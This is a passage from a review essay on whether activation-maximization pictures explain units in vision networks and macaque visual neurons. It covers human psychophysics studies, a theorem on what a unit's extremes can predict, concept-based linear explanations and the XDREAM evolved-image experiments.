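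The test changes images in only one way, by covering part of them with a square of fixed size, which may hide an eye together with the fur around it. Someone could understand a unit in finer detail than this test can reveal, and nobody has shown that people would fail if the fur were recoloured or only the eye removed. Later researchers have mostly used the task to compare ways of making pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes such a comparison for MACO, the method that fixes the strength of each wave at its average in natural images. The study had 174 participants and three networks, and both the type of picture and the network affected accuracy. Görgün and colleagues used the task in a survey to compare VITAL with other methods. A method can do best in these comparisons without helping people more than photographs do, and the MACO study did not include photographs as an aid.

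### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

The pictures might explain newer, larger networks better than InceptionV1, which is small and old. A larger network has more units, so it might have a separate one for each feature, whereas units in a small network have to respond to several. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea with the choice task, using more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people about 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images.

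When shown photographs, people scored around 80 per cent on all the networks, and none was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Scores were slightly lower for ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, the newest designs in the test. With synthetic pictures, scores tended to fall as the networks' classification accuracy rose. This may be partly because the method for making the pictures had been tuned on InceptionV1, and Zimmermann and colleagues could only partly adapt it to other networks. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes gave significantly more helpful synthetic pictures than an ordinary one, which fits the earlier finding that such networks produce recognizable pictures without regularization. Photographs were far more helpful even for that network.

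Small differences in score between networks may not mean much. ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the vision transformer 80, but when Colin and colleagues subtracted what people achieve with uninformative photographs, the vision transformer scored higher.

A slightly harder version of the test gave a more damaging result. In the easy version, the two test photographs are the ones that excite the unit most and least out of the whole collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, taking the exciting one from the 99th percentile, where it still excites the unit more than 99% of the collection does. With synthetic pictures as the aid, accuracy for ResNet-50 fell close to chance. It also fell sharply with photographs as the aid, and fell further at the 95th percentile.

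The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the very top of its range and to another just below, because the reference pictures would then show the wrong thing. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activity and found a single hump that tapers off smoothly, which they take as a sign that the unit behaves the same way throughout its range. A smooth distribution doesn't quite prove that, since a unit's responses to two different things could overlap. But a viewer with only the maximizing pictures would be no better off in that case, because the pictures don't show where one kind of behaviour gives way to another.

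*Feature Accentuation* (2024) addresses this difficulty by starting the search from a particular photograph instead of from noise. A penalty keeps the network's internal response close to its response to the original, so the resulting image looks like the photograph with the relevant parts exaggerated. In the paper's human test, the photograph to be explained excited a unit strongly but was unlike the unit's top photographs. Participants chose between two similar photographs, only one of which excited the unit. They scored 50.3 per cent with no aid, 55.9 with a top photograph and 58.4 with the exaggerated one. The paper reports a significant advantage for its method (p = 0.021), but the standard errors are about 5 points, and participants still chose wrongly in about four trials out of ten with the exaggerated photograph.

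Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running such tests on all of the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. They published their data so that others could build automatic measures. Zimmermann's group later replaced the human judge with a measure of how similar two images look. Colin and colleagues report that its scores correlate with human results, and that differences between networks come mainly from a minority of very uninterpretable units. Such a measure makes it possible to survey a whole network, but it has the same weakness as the choice task, because two images can look similar without activating the unit for the same reason.

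Colin and colleagues dropped the two-choice format in their main study, which tested features defined as directions in the activity of six vision transformers, rather than single units. Participants saw a MACO picture, nine photographs and heat maps of where the feature was active. They either clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph, or described the feature in words and rated their confidence. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the networks' median scores ranged from 71 to 86. People therefore learned something useful from the three aids together, but it is impossible to tell how much of that came from the synthetic picture.

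People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels. Yet DINOv2 came last on the clicking task, and different people's descriptions of its features agreed the least. In this case, people's confidence in their intuitive descriptions was a poor guide to whether they had found what activates a feature.

### Readable pictures and selective units

Another common inference is that a unit whose pictures all clearly show lighthouses is a lighthouse detector. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested this kind of inference on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. An image generator produced 100 pictures for each of 3,299 units. At least five people looked at each set of 100, decided whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if they did. Gale, Blything and colleagues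 (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, give the number of participants as 333.

| Layer of AlexNet | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Agreed name matches the most exciting photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| First fully connected layer | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

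The last column covers only units for which at least 80 per cent of viewers saw an object. The pictures worked well for output units, which training assigns to named classes. Few hidden-layer units had pictures that people consistently read as an object, and for those units the name people gave usually didn't match the photograph that activated the unit most. Everyone saw dogs in the pictures for one unit in the last convolutional layer. The photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but its preferred class was computer monitors by a measure that compares a unit's average activity across classes.

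Gale and colleagues then tested how selective the hidden units were and found nothing close to an object detector. Their best-known example is a unit in the first fully connected layer. Of the 60 photographs that excite it most, 59 show monarch butterflies, so an earlier standard would class it as a monarch detector. But 72 of the 1,241 monarch photographs that the network classifies correctly do not activate the unit at all. Even at the activation threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else, more than 99 per cent of the photographs above it show something other than a monarch. Monarchs are so rare among the 721,536 photographs that even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. The unit probably responds to something more common in monarchs than in other things.

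The figures of 3 and 4 per cent don't measure the share of units with informative pictures, because Gale and colleagues instructed participants to answer "no" when the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture. A clear picture of fur would therefore have counted as unreadable. There were also no highly selective hidden units, so readable pictures could not have identified any. The study does show that we can't conclude a unit detects dogs just because everyone sees a dog in its pictures.

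### Making explanations falsifiable

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Ari Morcos and Matthew Leavitt, then at Facebook AI Research, argued that this sort of mistake results from the way researchers work. They say a striking visualization gives people a strong feeling of understanding, whether or not it is faithful to the network. Researchers then assume, without checking, that the method reflects something important in the network and that the examples shown are typical.

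A thought experiment from Ferenc Huszár shows how an activity-maximizing image can mislead. A unit's activity tracks how probable an image is when every pixel varies independently at random around mid-grey. Images drawn this way look like television static, but the single most probable image is a uniform grey square, because grey is the most probable value for each pixel. An image has 150,000 pixel values, so a random draw practically never comes close to uniform grey. Activity maximization would return the grey square, and a viewer would have no reason to think of static.

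Their other case concerns saliency maps, which are heat maps meant to show which parts of an image led to a network's decision. Several saliency methods gave nearly the same map after researchers replaced all the network's learned weights with random ones. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right even when they had nothing to do with what the network had learned.

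Morcos and Leavitt propose turning each intuition into a claim that could be proved false. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" fails this test because no result would count against it. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable but weak, since finding them wouldn't show that the network needs them. Their strong version predicts that silencing curve-selective units will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that silencing more selective units will reduce it further. They also offer a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on curve-selective combinations of units, in which case silencing those combinations should do more damage. They also recommend measuring whatever can be measured and testing with people any method meant to inform them.

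An interpretation of a picture can also be tested by turning it into a prediction. "This unit is about dogs" predicts very little. A more testable claim is "This unit responds to fur texture, so covering the fur will lower its activity more than covering the eyes", because a new photograph could show it to be wrong. In effect, people made hundreds of such predictions in the occlusion experiment, which measured how many were right.

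### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of the method can answer all these results by saying that a picture is a source of ideas for the researcher to test by other means, not an explanation. Morcos and Leavitt explicitly accept this use. It has worked, for example, with the high-low frequency detectors, where other evidence confirmed the ideas researchers got from the pictures.

The defence is a good answer to the low scores. Crowd workers typically spent between 4 and 9 seconds on a trial and could not run experiments, whereas a researcher can spend a week on one unit and discard nine ideas out of ten. An accuracy of 68 per cent against 60 may be good enough for finding ideas to test. Gale and colleagues' finding is not a serious problem either, if the researcher treats "lighthouse detector" as a hypothesis and then counts the lighthouse images that do not activate the unit.

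Photographs are easier to obtain than synthetic pictures, and people answer faster and more accurately with them in the choice test. Synthetic pictures are therefore worth the extra trouble only if they suggest ideas that photographs don't. They sometimes do, as with the gravel unit whose top photograph showed a lizard. But if the two generally complemented each other, the mixed set of five photographs and four synthetic pictures should have beaten either kind alone in the occlusion test, and it didn't.

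The fall to near chance at the 99th percentile matters most for how researchers test their ideas about a unit. An idea that comes from the unit's maximum activity may hold only at that maximum. Checking it against only the unit's top photographs is convenient but will tend to confirm it. A useful test also has to include photographs that excite the unit moderately and ones that should excite it if the idea is right but don't. Given the ratings for DINOv2, researchers also shouldn't skip testing an idea because it feels obvious.

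Even with this defence, the original claim that optimized pictures let people see causes that photographs conceal lacks support for InceptionV1 and its human viewers. The claim clearly predicted an advantage for optimized pictures, and the occlusion experiment found no sign of one. The more modest claim that pictures are a good source of hypotheses remains largely untested, because none of these experiments followed up on people's first guesses. A direct test would give some researchers synthetic pictures and others photographs for the same units, ask both groups to write down what they think each unit responds to, and count how many of each group's hypotheses hold up when tested.

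## What the strongest response reveals about all the others

In the human tests, the synthetic pictures for a ResNet-50 unit hardly helped people once the test photographs were slightly less extreme. Some of those pictures may have been hard to read. But even a perfectly readable picture shows only the input at which a unit's activity peaks, and we can infer very little from that peak about the unit's activity on other inputs.

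### Two units with the same picture

Suppose that an image is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, and that all ordinary images lie below 0.95. One unit's activity is $f(x) = x$ for every image. Another unit's activity is

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 0.9\,(1-x) & \text{if } x < 0.95 \\ x & \text{if } x \ge 0.95 \end{cases}$$

Both units are most active at $x = 1$, so activity maximization gives the same image for both. Yet $f(0.2) = 0.2$ and $f(0.8) = 0.8$, while $g(0.2) = 0.72$ and $g(0.8) = 0.18$. Someone who assumes that a unit responds more to images closer to the optimum will correctly predict which of any two ordinary images gets the stronger response for $f$, but will always be wrong for $g$.

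Studying the peak more closely doesn't help distinguish the units, because the two functions are identical from 0.95 upwards. A researcher who altered the optimal image slightly would still measure identical responses from the two units. The jump in $g$ at 0.95 is unrealistic, but the argument also holds with a steep ramp in its place.

Other evidence does separate the two units. Gradient ascent on $g$ from $x = 0.2$ stops at $x = 0$, where the activity is 0.9, so running several searches would find a second peak. The units also have different least exciting images, $x = 0$ for $f$ and a point just below 0.95 for $g$. Neuroscientists have made least exciting images for neurons in V1 and V4 too. The easiest way to tell the units apart is to measure their responses to two ordinary images.

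The example puts the peak outside the range of ordinary images because that is where it usually lies in practice. Geirhos and colleagues observed a large gap in ResNet-50 between the activity that synthetic and natural images produce.

### What it means to predict a unit from its picture

Researchers often claim that these pictures help people understand a unit, but rarely define understanding. Geirhos and colleagues propose testing it by whether a person can use the picture to predict the unit's activity for a new image. They distinguish three levels of success: predicting the activity exactly, predicting it within some margin, and predicting only whether it is closer to the unit's highest or lowest activity.

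Their theory gives the viewer more than activity maximization usually provides. The viewer receives

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max}),$$

which is the exact image with the lowest activity, the exact image with the highest, and both activity values. A decoder is any rule that turns these four items into a prediction for every possible image. It could be a person's judgement or a computer program. Its error is the largest difference between predicted and actual activity on any image.

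One decoder needs no insight at all. It predicts the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for every image, so it is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that no decoder can guarantee anything better. For any unit and any decoder, there is a function with the same $\Phi$ for which the decoder's error is at least

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The proof needs only two simple functions. Let both have their lowest value, 0, at $x = 0$ and their highest value, 1, at $x = 1$. One stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs in a straight line to 1. The other climbs in a straight line to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. A decoder receives the same four items for both functions, so it makes the same prediction at $x = 0.5$, where one function is 0 and the other is 1. It must therefore be wrong by at least half the range for one of them. It must also be wrong for one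 of them about whether the activity is closer to the highest or the lowest value. (The flat stretches create ties for the extremes, but tilting them very slightly removes the ties and hardly changes the argument.)

Neural networks can compute both functions exactly, so it doesn't help to know that the function belongs to a neural network. Knowing that training minimized the network's average error on some distribution of data doesn't help either. Stronger assumptions restore some prediction:

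| What the viewer knows about the function | What the two extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or untrained | Nothing better than predicting the midpoint |
| It consists of straight pieces, or never falls as the inputs rise | Nothing better than predicting the midpoint |
| It is convex, so it never bends downwards | At best, an error of a quarter of the range |
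| It has a known limit on its steepness | Useful predictions only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | Exact prediction in some cases, nothing in others |
| It is a straight line in one input, or constant | Exact prediction everywhere |

A limit on steepness helps because a function that can only rise slowly must climb for most of the distance between its two extremes. If the limit is at least twice the average slope between them, the function can stay flat for half the distance and climb in the other half, as in the proof. Ordinary image networks are probably far too steep for this to help, judging by their errors on adversarial examples. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes are less steep, which fits the finding that their pictures helped people more but doesn't show that steepness was the reason.

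The weighted sum is the most surprising entry. For example, an image might have two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). One unit's activity is $0.99x_1 + 0.01(1 - x_2)$, so it depends almost entirely on the first pixel. Another's is $0.01x_1 + 0.99(1 - x_2)$, so it depends almost entirely on the second. Both units respond most to a bright first pixel and a dark second pixel, and least to the reverse. But when both pixels are bright, the first unit's activity is 0.99 and the second's is 0.01. The image that maximizes both units' activity therefore doesn't show which pixel matters more to each unit.

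The problem arises because the search pushes every pixel to its limit, however small its weight. With the penalty on overall magnitude described earlier, each pixel's value is proportional to its weight, so the picture does explain a weighted sum. Here, adding a prior makes the picture more informative about the unit. Geirhos and colleagues note that this kind of regularization could make prediction reliable for such functions.

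Photographs that strongly excite a unit have the same limitation. Two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently close to those peaks. So the theory gives no reason to prefer photographs as explanations, although people predict a unit's responses better with them.

The theorems also allow for people predicting better than chance, since a person's way of interpreting pictures may happen to suit a particular unit. But for every such unit, some other function has the same extremes and would mislead that person. Geirhos and colleagues know of no way for the viewer to tell in advance which of the two they are looking at.

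### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

One could naturally object that nobody trains a network to compute $g$. The theorems cover every function that shares a given picture, but training on photographs produces only a tiny fraction of those functions. If the functions it produces behave similarly at the peak and elsewhere, the picture could be a good guide in practice.

There is good evidence that training is selective. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks to learn yes-or-no functions of seven binary variables. They used 64 of the 128 possible inputs for training and the rest for testing, which leaves $2^{64}$, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$, functions that fit the training data perfectly. Picking one of these at random would do no better than chance on the test. The networks did much better when the target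 function was simple, because even before training, random weights are far more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones. When the researchers weakened this bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, the networks made more errors on simple targets.

These were small networks, not image classifiers. More importantly, a bias towards simplicity doesn't rule out the counterexamples, because a function that stays flat and then climbs is about as simple as one that climbs and then stays flat. Geirhos and colleagues make this point themselves and concede that their analysis concerns the worst case. Nobody knows how often training on real images produces such functions, and the paper leaves this as an open problem.

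They found a hint that some units are closer to the favourable cases in the theory. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started a search from each of the 20 photographs that excited the unit most and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. People had found it easier to predict units whose searches began in a straighter line (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.001). However, the relation weakened when they included later steps, and people's scores were almost unrelated to how far the whole search strayed from a straight line. They call the evidence preliminary. If it holds up, researchers could use the straightness of a unit's searches to decide how far to trust its picture.

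The reply also depends on how the picture excites the unit. If the picture for a cat unit excites the unit through the same ears, paws and fur that make it respond to photographs of cats, then the peak is closely related to the unit's ordinary behaviour. Researchers can check inside a network whether the picture works this way.

### Comparing the paths of synthetic and natural images

Geirhos and colleagues ran this check on an unaltered InceptionV1. They used units in the last layer, because training assigns each of those units to a known class. They drew ten classes at random, having estimated that comparing photographs across all 1,000 would take about 1,800 years of computing. For each class, they made ten pictures with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method. They passed these pictures and correctly classified photographs through the network, and calculated how similar the resulting activity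 was in each of 138 layers and sub-layers.

Their main measure was a rank correlation, which is high when the values that are large for one image are also large for the other. They scaled it so that two photographs of the same class typically score 1 and two photographs of different classes typically score 0.

Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the similarity between a class's pictures and its photographs was about 0, meaning that a cat picture produced activity no more like that of a cat photograph than a pizza photograph did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

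A mismatch in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a picture can have unusual colours or textures and still show a cat. The mismatch matters more in the middle of the network, where Olah and colleagues described units that respond to parts of objects. If the pictures contained the same parts as the photographs, the activity there should have been similar.

Ordinary unfamiliarity can't explain the unusual activity that synthetic pictures produce. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by recalculating the scale with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the same classes, on which standard networks are 10 to 15 per cent less accurate, and NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class remained much more similar to each other than synthetic pictures were to photographs, except in the last few layers.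 Synthetic pictures may, however, be much stranger than anything in either collection.

The correlation also depends on where things are in the image, because the largest layer supplies 802,816 values, one for each filter at each position. The scale allows for differences in layout between two photographs of cats, but photographers tend to put the cat near the middle, while a synthetic picture often repeats the same feature throughout. Part of the mismatch could therefore come from layout rather than missing features. Averaging each filter's activity over all positions before comparing the images would help separate the two explanations.

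Passing the check would not prove that a picture is accurate either. Suppose a unit responds to grass, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and the unit's picture shows a realistic cow in a meadow. The picture would produce much the same activity as the photographs, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

Görgün and colleagues found related evidence in a newer network, ResNet-50. They made a two-dimensional map of the activity in its next-to-last layer for activity-maximization images and photographs of five dog breeds. The photographs formed five separate clusters, while the images made with a Fourier search all fell at one point, away from every photograph. Such maps distort distances, but a simpler measurement supports the same conclusion. ResNet-50 assigned only 21 per cent of the Fourier images to the class whose unit they were meant to maximize.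 For the rest, the unit for some other class was more active.

In a summary of their work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. One reason is that a network's pictures can change while its behaviour on natural images stays the same, as with the donut picture for the feather unit.

The path measurements are consistent with only a weaker version of the reply. Training excludes most functions, and people predict real units better than chance. A picture can also activate the right unit through an unusual path and still show the right thing, as it usually did when people named the objects in pictures for AlexNet's output units. But the original reply depends on the peak and the ordinary responses sharing causes inside the network, and for these ten classes there was no sign of that until the last third of the layers. The pictures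 may show what an output unit responds to, but they are poor evidence of how the network arrives at that response for a photograph. The comparison has not yet been done for hidden units, which most published pictures depict.

### How much of a unit's effect comes from its strongest responses

Even an accurate account of a unit's strongest responses could leave out most of what the unit does for the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much. They went through the units of ResNet-50 one at a time, set each unit's activity to zero, and recorded how the network's output changed for each of 50,000 photographs. A photograph's impact, $I(x)$, averages the change in accuracy and the change in loss, which is the penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly they excited the unit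 and calculated

$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i \le \beta N} |I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} |I(x_j)|}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of photographs, $x_{(1)}$ is the photograph that excites the unit most, and $\beta$ is the fraction of photographs taken from the top of the ranking. If all photographs mattered equally, $TI(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$.

| Most exciting photographs | Share of effect, all units | First layer | Last block of layers |
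|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

The 100 photographs that evoke the unit's strongest responses each have, on average, between seven and eight times the impact of a typical photograph. But there are so few of them that more than 98 per cent of the unit's effect comes from other photographs. In the first layer, strong responses are hardly more important than average ones.

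The exact shares depend on using zero as the replacement value. Setting a unit to zero also removes its average level of activity, so it has some effect even on photographs that excite the unit moderately. Replacing the activity with the unit's average would probably have given the extremes a larger share. The experiment also measures what the unit's activity causes later in the network, not what in the image causes that activity. It shows how much of the unit's effect an explanation of the peak leaves out, whether or not that explanation is correct.

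The omission matters because a unit's weaker responses can be to different things from its strongest ones. Oikarinen and Weng found one unit in ResNet-50's last block that responds to birds at most levels of activity, though to different kinds at different levels. But unit 136 in the same block responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs and similar animals, so a viewer who saw only what activates it most would have no reason to think of dogs.

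*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports something similar in language models, where suppressing a unit only within one range of its activity removes a concept and damages other concepts less than silencing the unit completely does.

### Describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng propose replacing the single label or picture with a formula that predicts activity over the whole range:

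$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

$P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in image $x$, and the weight $w_i$ is how much that concept adds to the predicted activity. One explanation of a snow-related unit begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

To find the weights, they first estimate the probability of each concept in each photograph, either from existing labels or with SigLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. They fit the weights on 70 per cent of the photographs, with a penalty for using many concepts. They then add concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stop when another would barely improve the predictions. Units in the last block of ResNet-50 ended up with between four and five concepts on average.

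They tested the formulas on 10,000 photographs they had not used for fitting, with a different SigLIP model estimating which concepts were present. Predicted and actual activity had an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best older method, which gives each unit a single label. A correlation of 0.38 still accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in a unit's activity.

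A stricter test replaced the units' real activity in the network with the predicted activity. On a scale where always using a unit's average activity scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, the formulas scored 0.07 and the best older method scored 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that these scores are low. They suspect that much of the difficulty is that the units have no simple explanation, though the formulas or the model that applies them may also be at fault.

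The weighted sum has another weakness, which activity maximization was meant to avoid. Because the weights come from photographs, a concept can get a high weight just by appearing alongside the real cause. One unit's formula combines coral reefs, fish and digital clocks, which suggests that the unit responds to unrelated things. But a second formula for the same unit includes "fluorescent" and "darkness", so the unit may respond to anything that glows against a dark background. Testing this would require changing the images, for example by showing the same clock in daylight.

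Still, researchers can measure the errors of a formula that covers the whole range of responses, while a description checked only against the strongest responses can look perfect and be badly wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a unit that responds only to pets and six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If they look only at the images that excite the unit and score a description by the share it fits, "pet" and "animal" both score 1. A fairer score divides the number of images that both excite the unit and fit the description by the number that do either. "Pet" still scores 1, but "animal" scores 0.5.

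They then tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions by altering the labels that mark where a concept is present. A sound score should fall when they delete half of the correct labels and when they add labels where the concept is absent. Only five of the 18 passed both tests. Scoring a description only on the images that most excite the neuron failed at least one.

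## Images evolved from neuronal firing in monkey inferotemporal cortex

Researchers can run 50,000 photographs through an artificial network and record how a unit responds to each. With a living neuron, they typically have time for only 100 to 10,000, as Xiao and Kreiman (2019) note in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*. Their conclusions about the neuron therefore depend heavily on which pictures they choose. Neuroscientists call a cell in IT a "face neuron" if it fires more for photographs of faces than of other things, and the name suggests that nothing excites the cell more than a face. Activity maximization can test this, because the search is not limited to pictures of things that have names.

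In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used a closed-loop search of this kind, which they called XDREAM, on neurons in awake macaques.

### A search that runs on spike counts

Because a living neuron provides no gradient, Ponce and colleagues searched over the codes of an image generator trained on more than a million photographs. It turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels. The search goes like this:

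1. Start with 40 codes that produce blurry grey textures.
2. Show each image once, for a tenth of a second, to a monkey that is keeping its gaze on a small spot. The monkey gets water or juice for holding its gaze and has no other task.
3. Count the neuron's spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appears, and subtract the background rate.
4. Keep the ten codes whose images produced the most firing.
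5. Make 30 new codes, each from two parents. One parent supplies three quarters of the numbers and the other supplies the rest. Each number then has a one-in-four chance of a random change.
6. Show the new set of 40 images, and repeat for up to 250 generations. This takes one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey cooperates.

The chance that code $i$ becomes a parent is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/2}}$$

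where $z_i$ is how many standard deviations the response to its image lies above the average for that generation. An image two standard deviations above the average is about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as an average image. This is a mild preference, which makes sense when each image appears only once per generation and firing is noisy. A much steeper rule would let a single lucky response take over the search.

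A full run presents synthetic images 250 × 40 = 10,000 times, as many times as a single pixel-by-pixel estimate of the gradient would need for a 100 × 100 image.

Ponce and colleagues first tested the method on units of CaffeNet, where they could check the answer. They used only the units' activity, as they would with neurons, and most of the evolved images excited their units more than any of 1.4 million photographs did. Xiao and Kreiman got similar results with several other networks, even though the generator had been trained on CaffeNet's features. Ponce and colleagues also ran six searches in V1, where neurons respond to oriented edges, in a seventh monkey. They compared the orientations in the part of each evolved image that fell on the receptive field with the neuron's responses to stripes at different orientations. The average correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.01 for shuffled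 data.

### How strongly the evolved images excite neurons

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 searches at recording sites in the inferotemporal cortex of six monkeys. Firing in response to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of the searches, and the average rise was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal. They also showed the monkeys reference pictures, mostly photographs, throughout each search. Firing in response to these stayed about level or fell slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more active overall.

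The advantage over photographs was less consistent. For each search, Ponce and colleagues compared the strongest response to any synthetic image with the strongest response to any reference picture. The two differed significantly in 25 of the 46 searches, and the synthetic image evoked the stronger response in 24 of those.

In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021), Rose, Johnson and colleagues ran more than 250 searches in two monkeys with the same generator but a different search algorithm. For comparison, they picked reference pictures that already produced strong firing at each site. The final synthetic images produced more firing than these pictures in 97 and 89 per cent of searches at the border of V1 and V2 (one figure for each monkey), 79 and 67 per cent in V4, and 61 and 55 per cent in IT. Searches in IT took about 17 generations to reach half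 of the final response, compared with 10 to 12 in V1 and V2.

These comparisons favour the synthetic images somewhat, because a search tries thousands of images and concentrates on the kinds that produce high activity, while the photographs are a fixed set of at most 2,550. But Xiao and Kreiman's results for artificial units suggest that adding more photographs would not always remove this advantage. For one CaffeNet unit, the best of 1.4 million photographs produced an activity of 40.6, while the evolved image produced 72.4.

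An evolved image may not be the one that activates the neuron most, and Ponce and colleagues don't claim that it is. When Xiao and Kreiman started their searches from photographs that a unit already responded to strongly, units in later layers reached somewhat higher activity than when the searches started from photographs they responded to weakly. So 10,000 presentations are not always enough to reach the maximum.

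Ponce and colleagues also found that a neuron's responses to photographs poorly predicted its response to the evolved images. They fitted a model based on CaffeNet's features to one neuron's responses to about 2,500 photographs. The model predicted responses to other photographs fairly well but underestimated the firing for evolved images, and the same happened with a second neuron. The gap between a unit's peak and its ordinary behaviour therefore appears in cortex as well as in artificial networks, though a better model might have closed some of it.

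### What the images look like

The best-documented neuron is Ri-10, a single cell in PIT. Ponce and colleagues ran three separate searches on it on different days, and each ended with a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller round pink or brown region with several small dark spots. Five of the ten photographs that excited this neuron most showed a monkey's head and torso. Someone who knows this can easily see a monkey in the evolved images, but it is much harder to say what they show without that knowledge.

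Other sites produced a wide variety of images:

| Recording site | Evolved image | What it responded to among photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ge-17 | A tan area with two large black dots side by side and a light area below | Monkey faces |
| Ge-7 | Something like a person in a mask and gown | A member of the animal-care staff in protective clothing |
| Jo-6 | Something like a mammal's body, whole in one search and partial in the other | Various body parts |
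| Y1-14 | Shapes with straight edges and corners | Scenes |

At site Jo-5, in a region selective for objects, the evolved image was a small black square. The images for Ge-7 are striking because the method used no information about the staff who visited the monkeys every day. Photographs also drove Ge-7 slightly more than the evolved image did, by four spikes per second.

Interpreting the images requires knowing details of the experiment. For the face-selective site Ri-23, Ponce and colleagues advise covering the right half of the image to see the face. This makes sense because the electrodes were in the right hemisphere, which receives signals from the left half of the visual field. Some images also contain a patch of the same shape just right of the centre. Ponce and colleagues recognized it as a fault of the generator because it appeared in the same place in simulated searches. A viewer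 who hadn't been told this couldn't know that the patch is unrelated to the neuron.

Repeated searches at one site gave images that were similar but not identical. To measure the similarity, Ponce and colleagues compared pairs of images from the same site with pairs from different monkeys. On their best measure, a simple similarity threshold separated the two kinds of pair about as well as it did for artificial units. Images from two neighbouring sites in one monkey would probably be harder to tell apart, because neighbouring sites often respond to similar things.

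Noisy firing and the algorithm's random changes could explain why repeated searches on the same neuron produce different images, but the neuron may also respond equally well to several images. Ponce and colleagues doubt that a neuron should have a single best stimulus. Many inputs will excite a cell about equally if it tolerates changes in position or colour, and each search ends at one of them.

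The evolved images can help predict how a neuron responds to other pictures. For several sites in three monkeys, Ponce and colleagues used AlexNet's internal features to find photographs that were close to the evolved image, moderately far from it, or very far from it. They showed these photographs to the same neurons within the same session. The closest photographs produced the most firing, and the median drop for each step away was between 6 and 21 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. But AlexNet, rather than a person, judged the similarity, and it sorted the photographs into only three groups. Repeating the procedure with the neuron's best photograph in place of the evolved image would show whether the evolved image adds any information beyond that photograph.

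They also tested whether a neuron still ranks images in the same order when the images change in position, size and rotation. The order held up better for three photographs than for three evolved images, and they suggest that neurons tolerate such changes less well when the stimulus is close to the best one. A simpler explanation is that the photographs' order was easier to preserve. The photographs were one close, one moderate and one distant match to the evolved image, while the evolved images all came from the final generation and presumably excited the neuron about equally, so small fluctuations would be enough to reorder them.

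Rose and colleagues looked for patterns across many searches. Images from the border of V1 and V2 often contained black and white contours, those from V4 had more curves, and those from IT had features resembling faces, bodies and fruit. To check these impressions, they measured how strongly the images excited groups of AlexNet units selective for each kind of feature. In both monkeys, units selective for body parts responded most to the images from IT. Face-selective units showed the same trend, but it fell just short of significance in each monkey.

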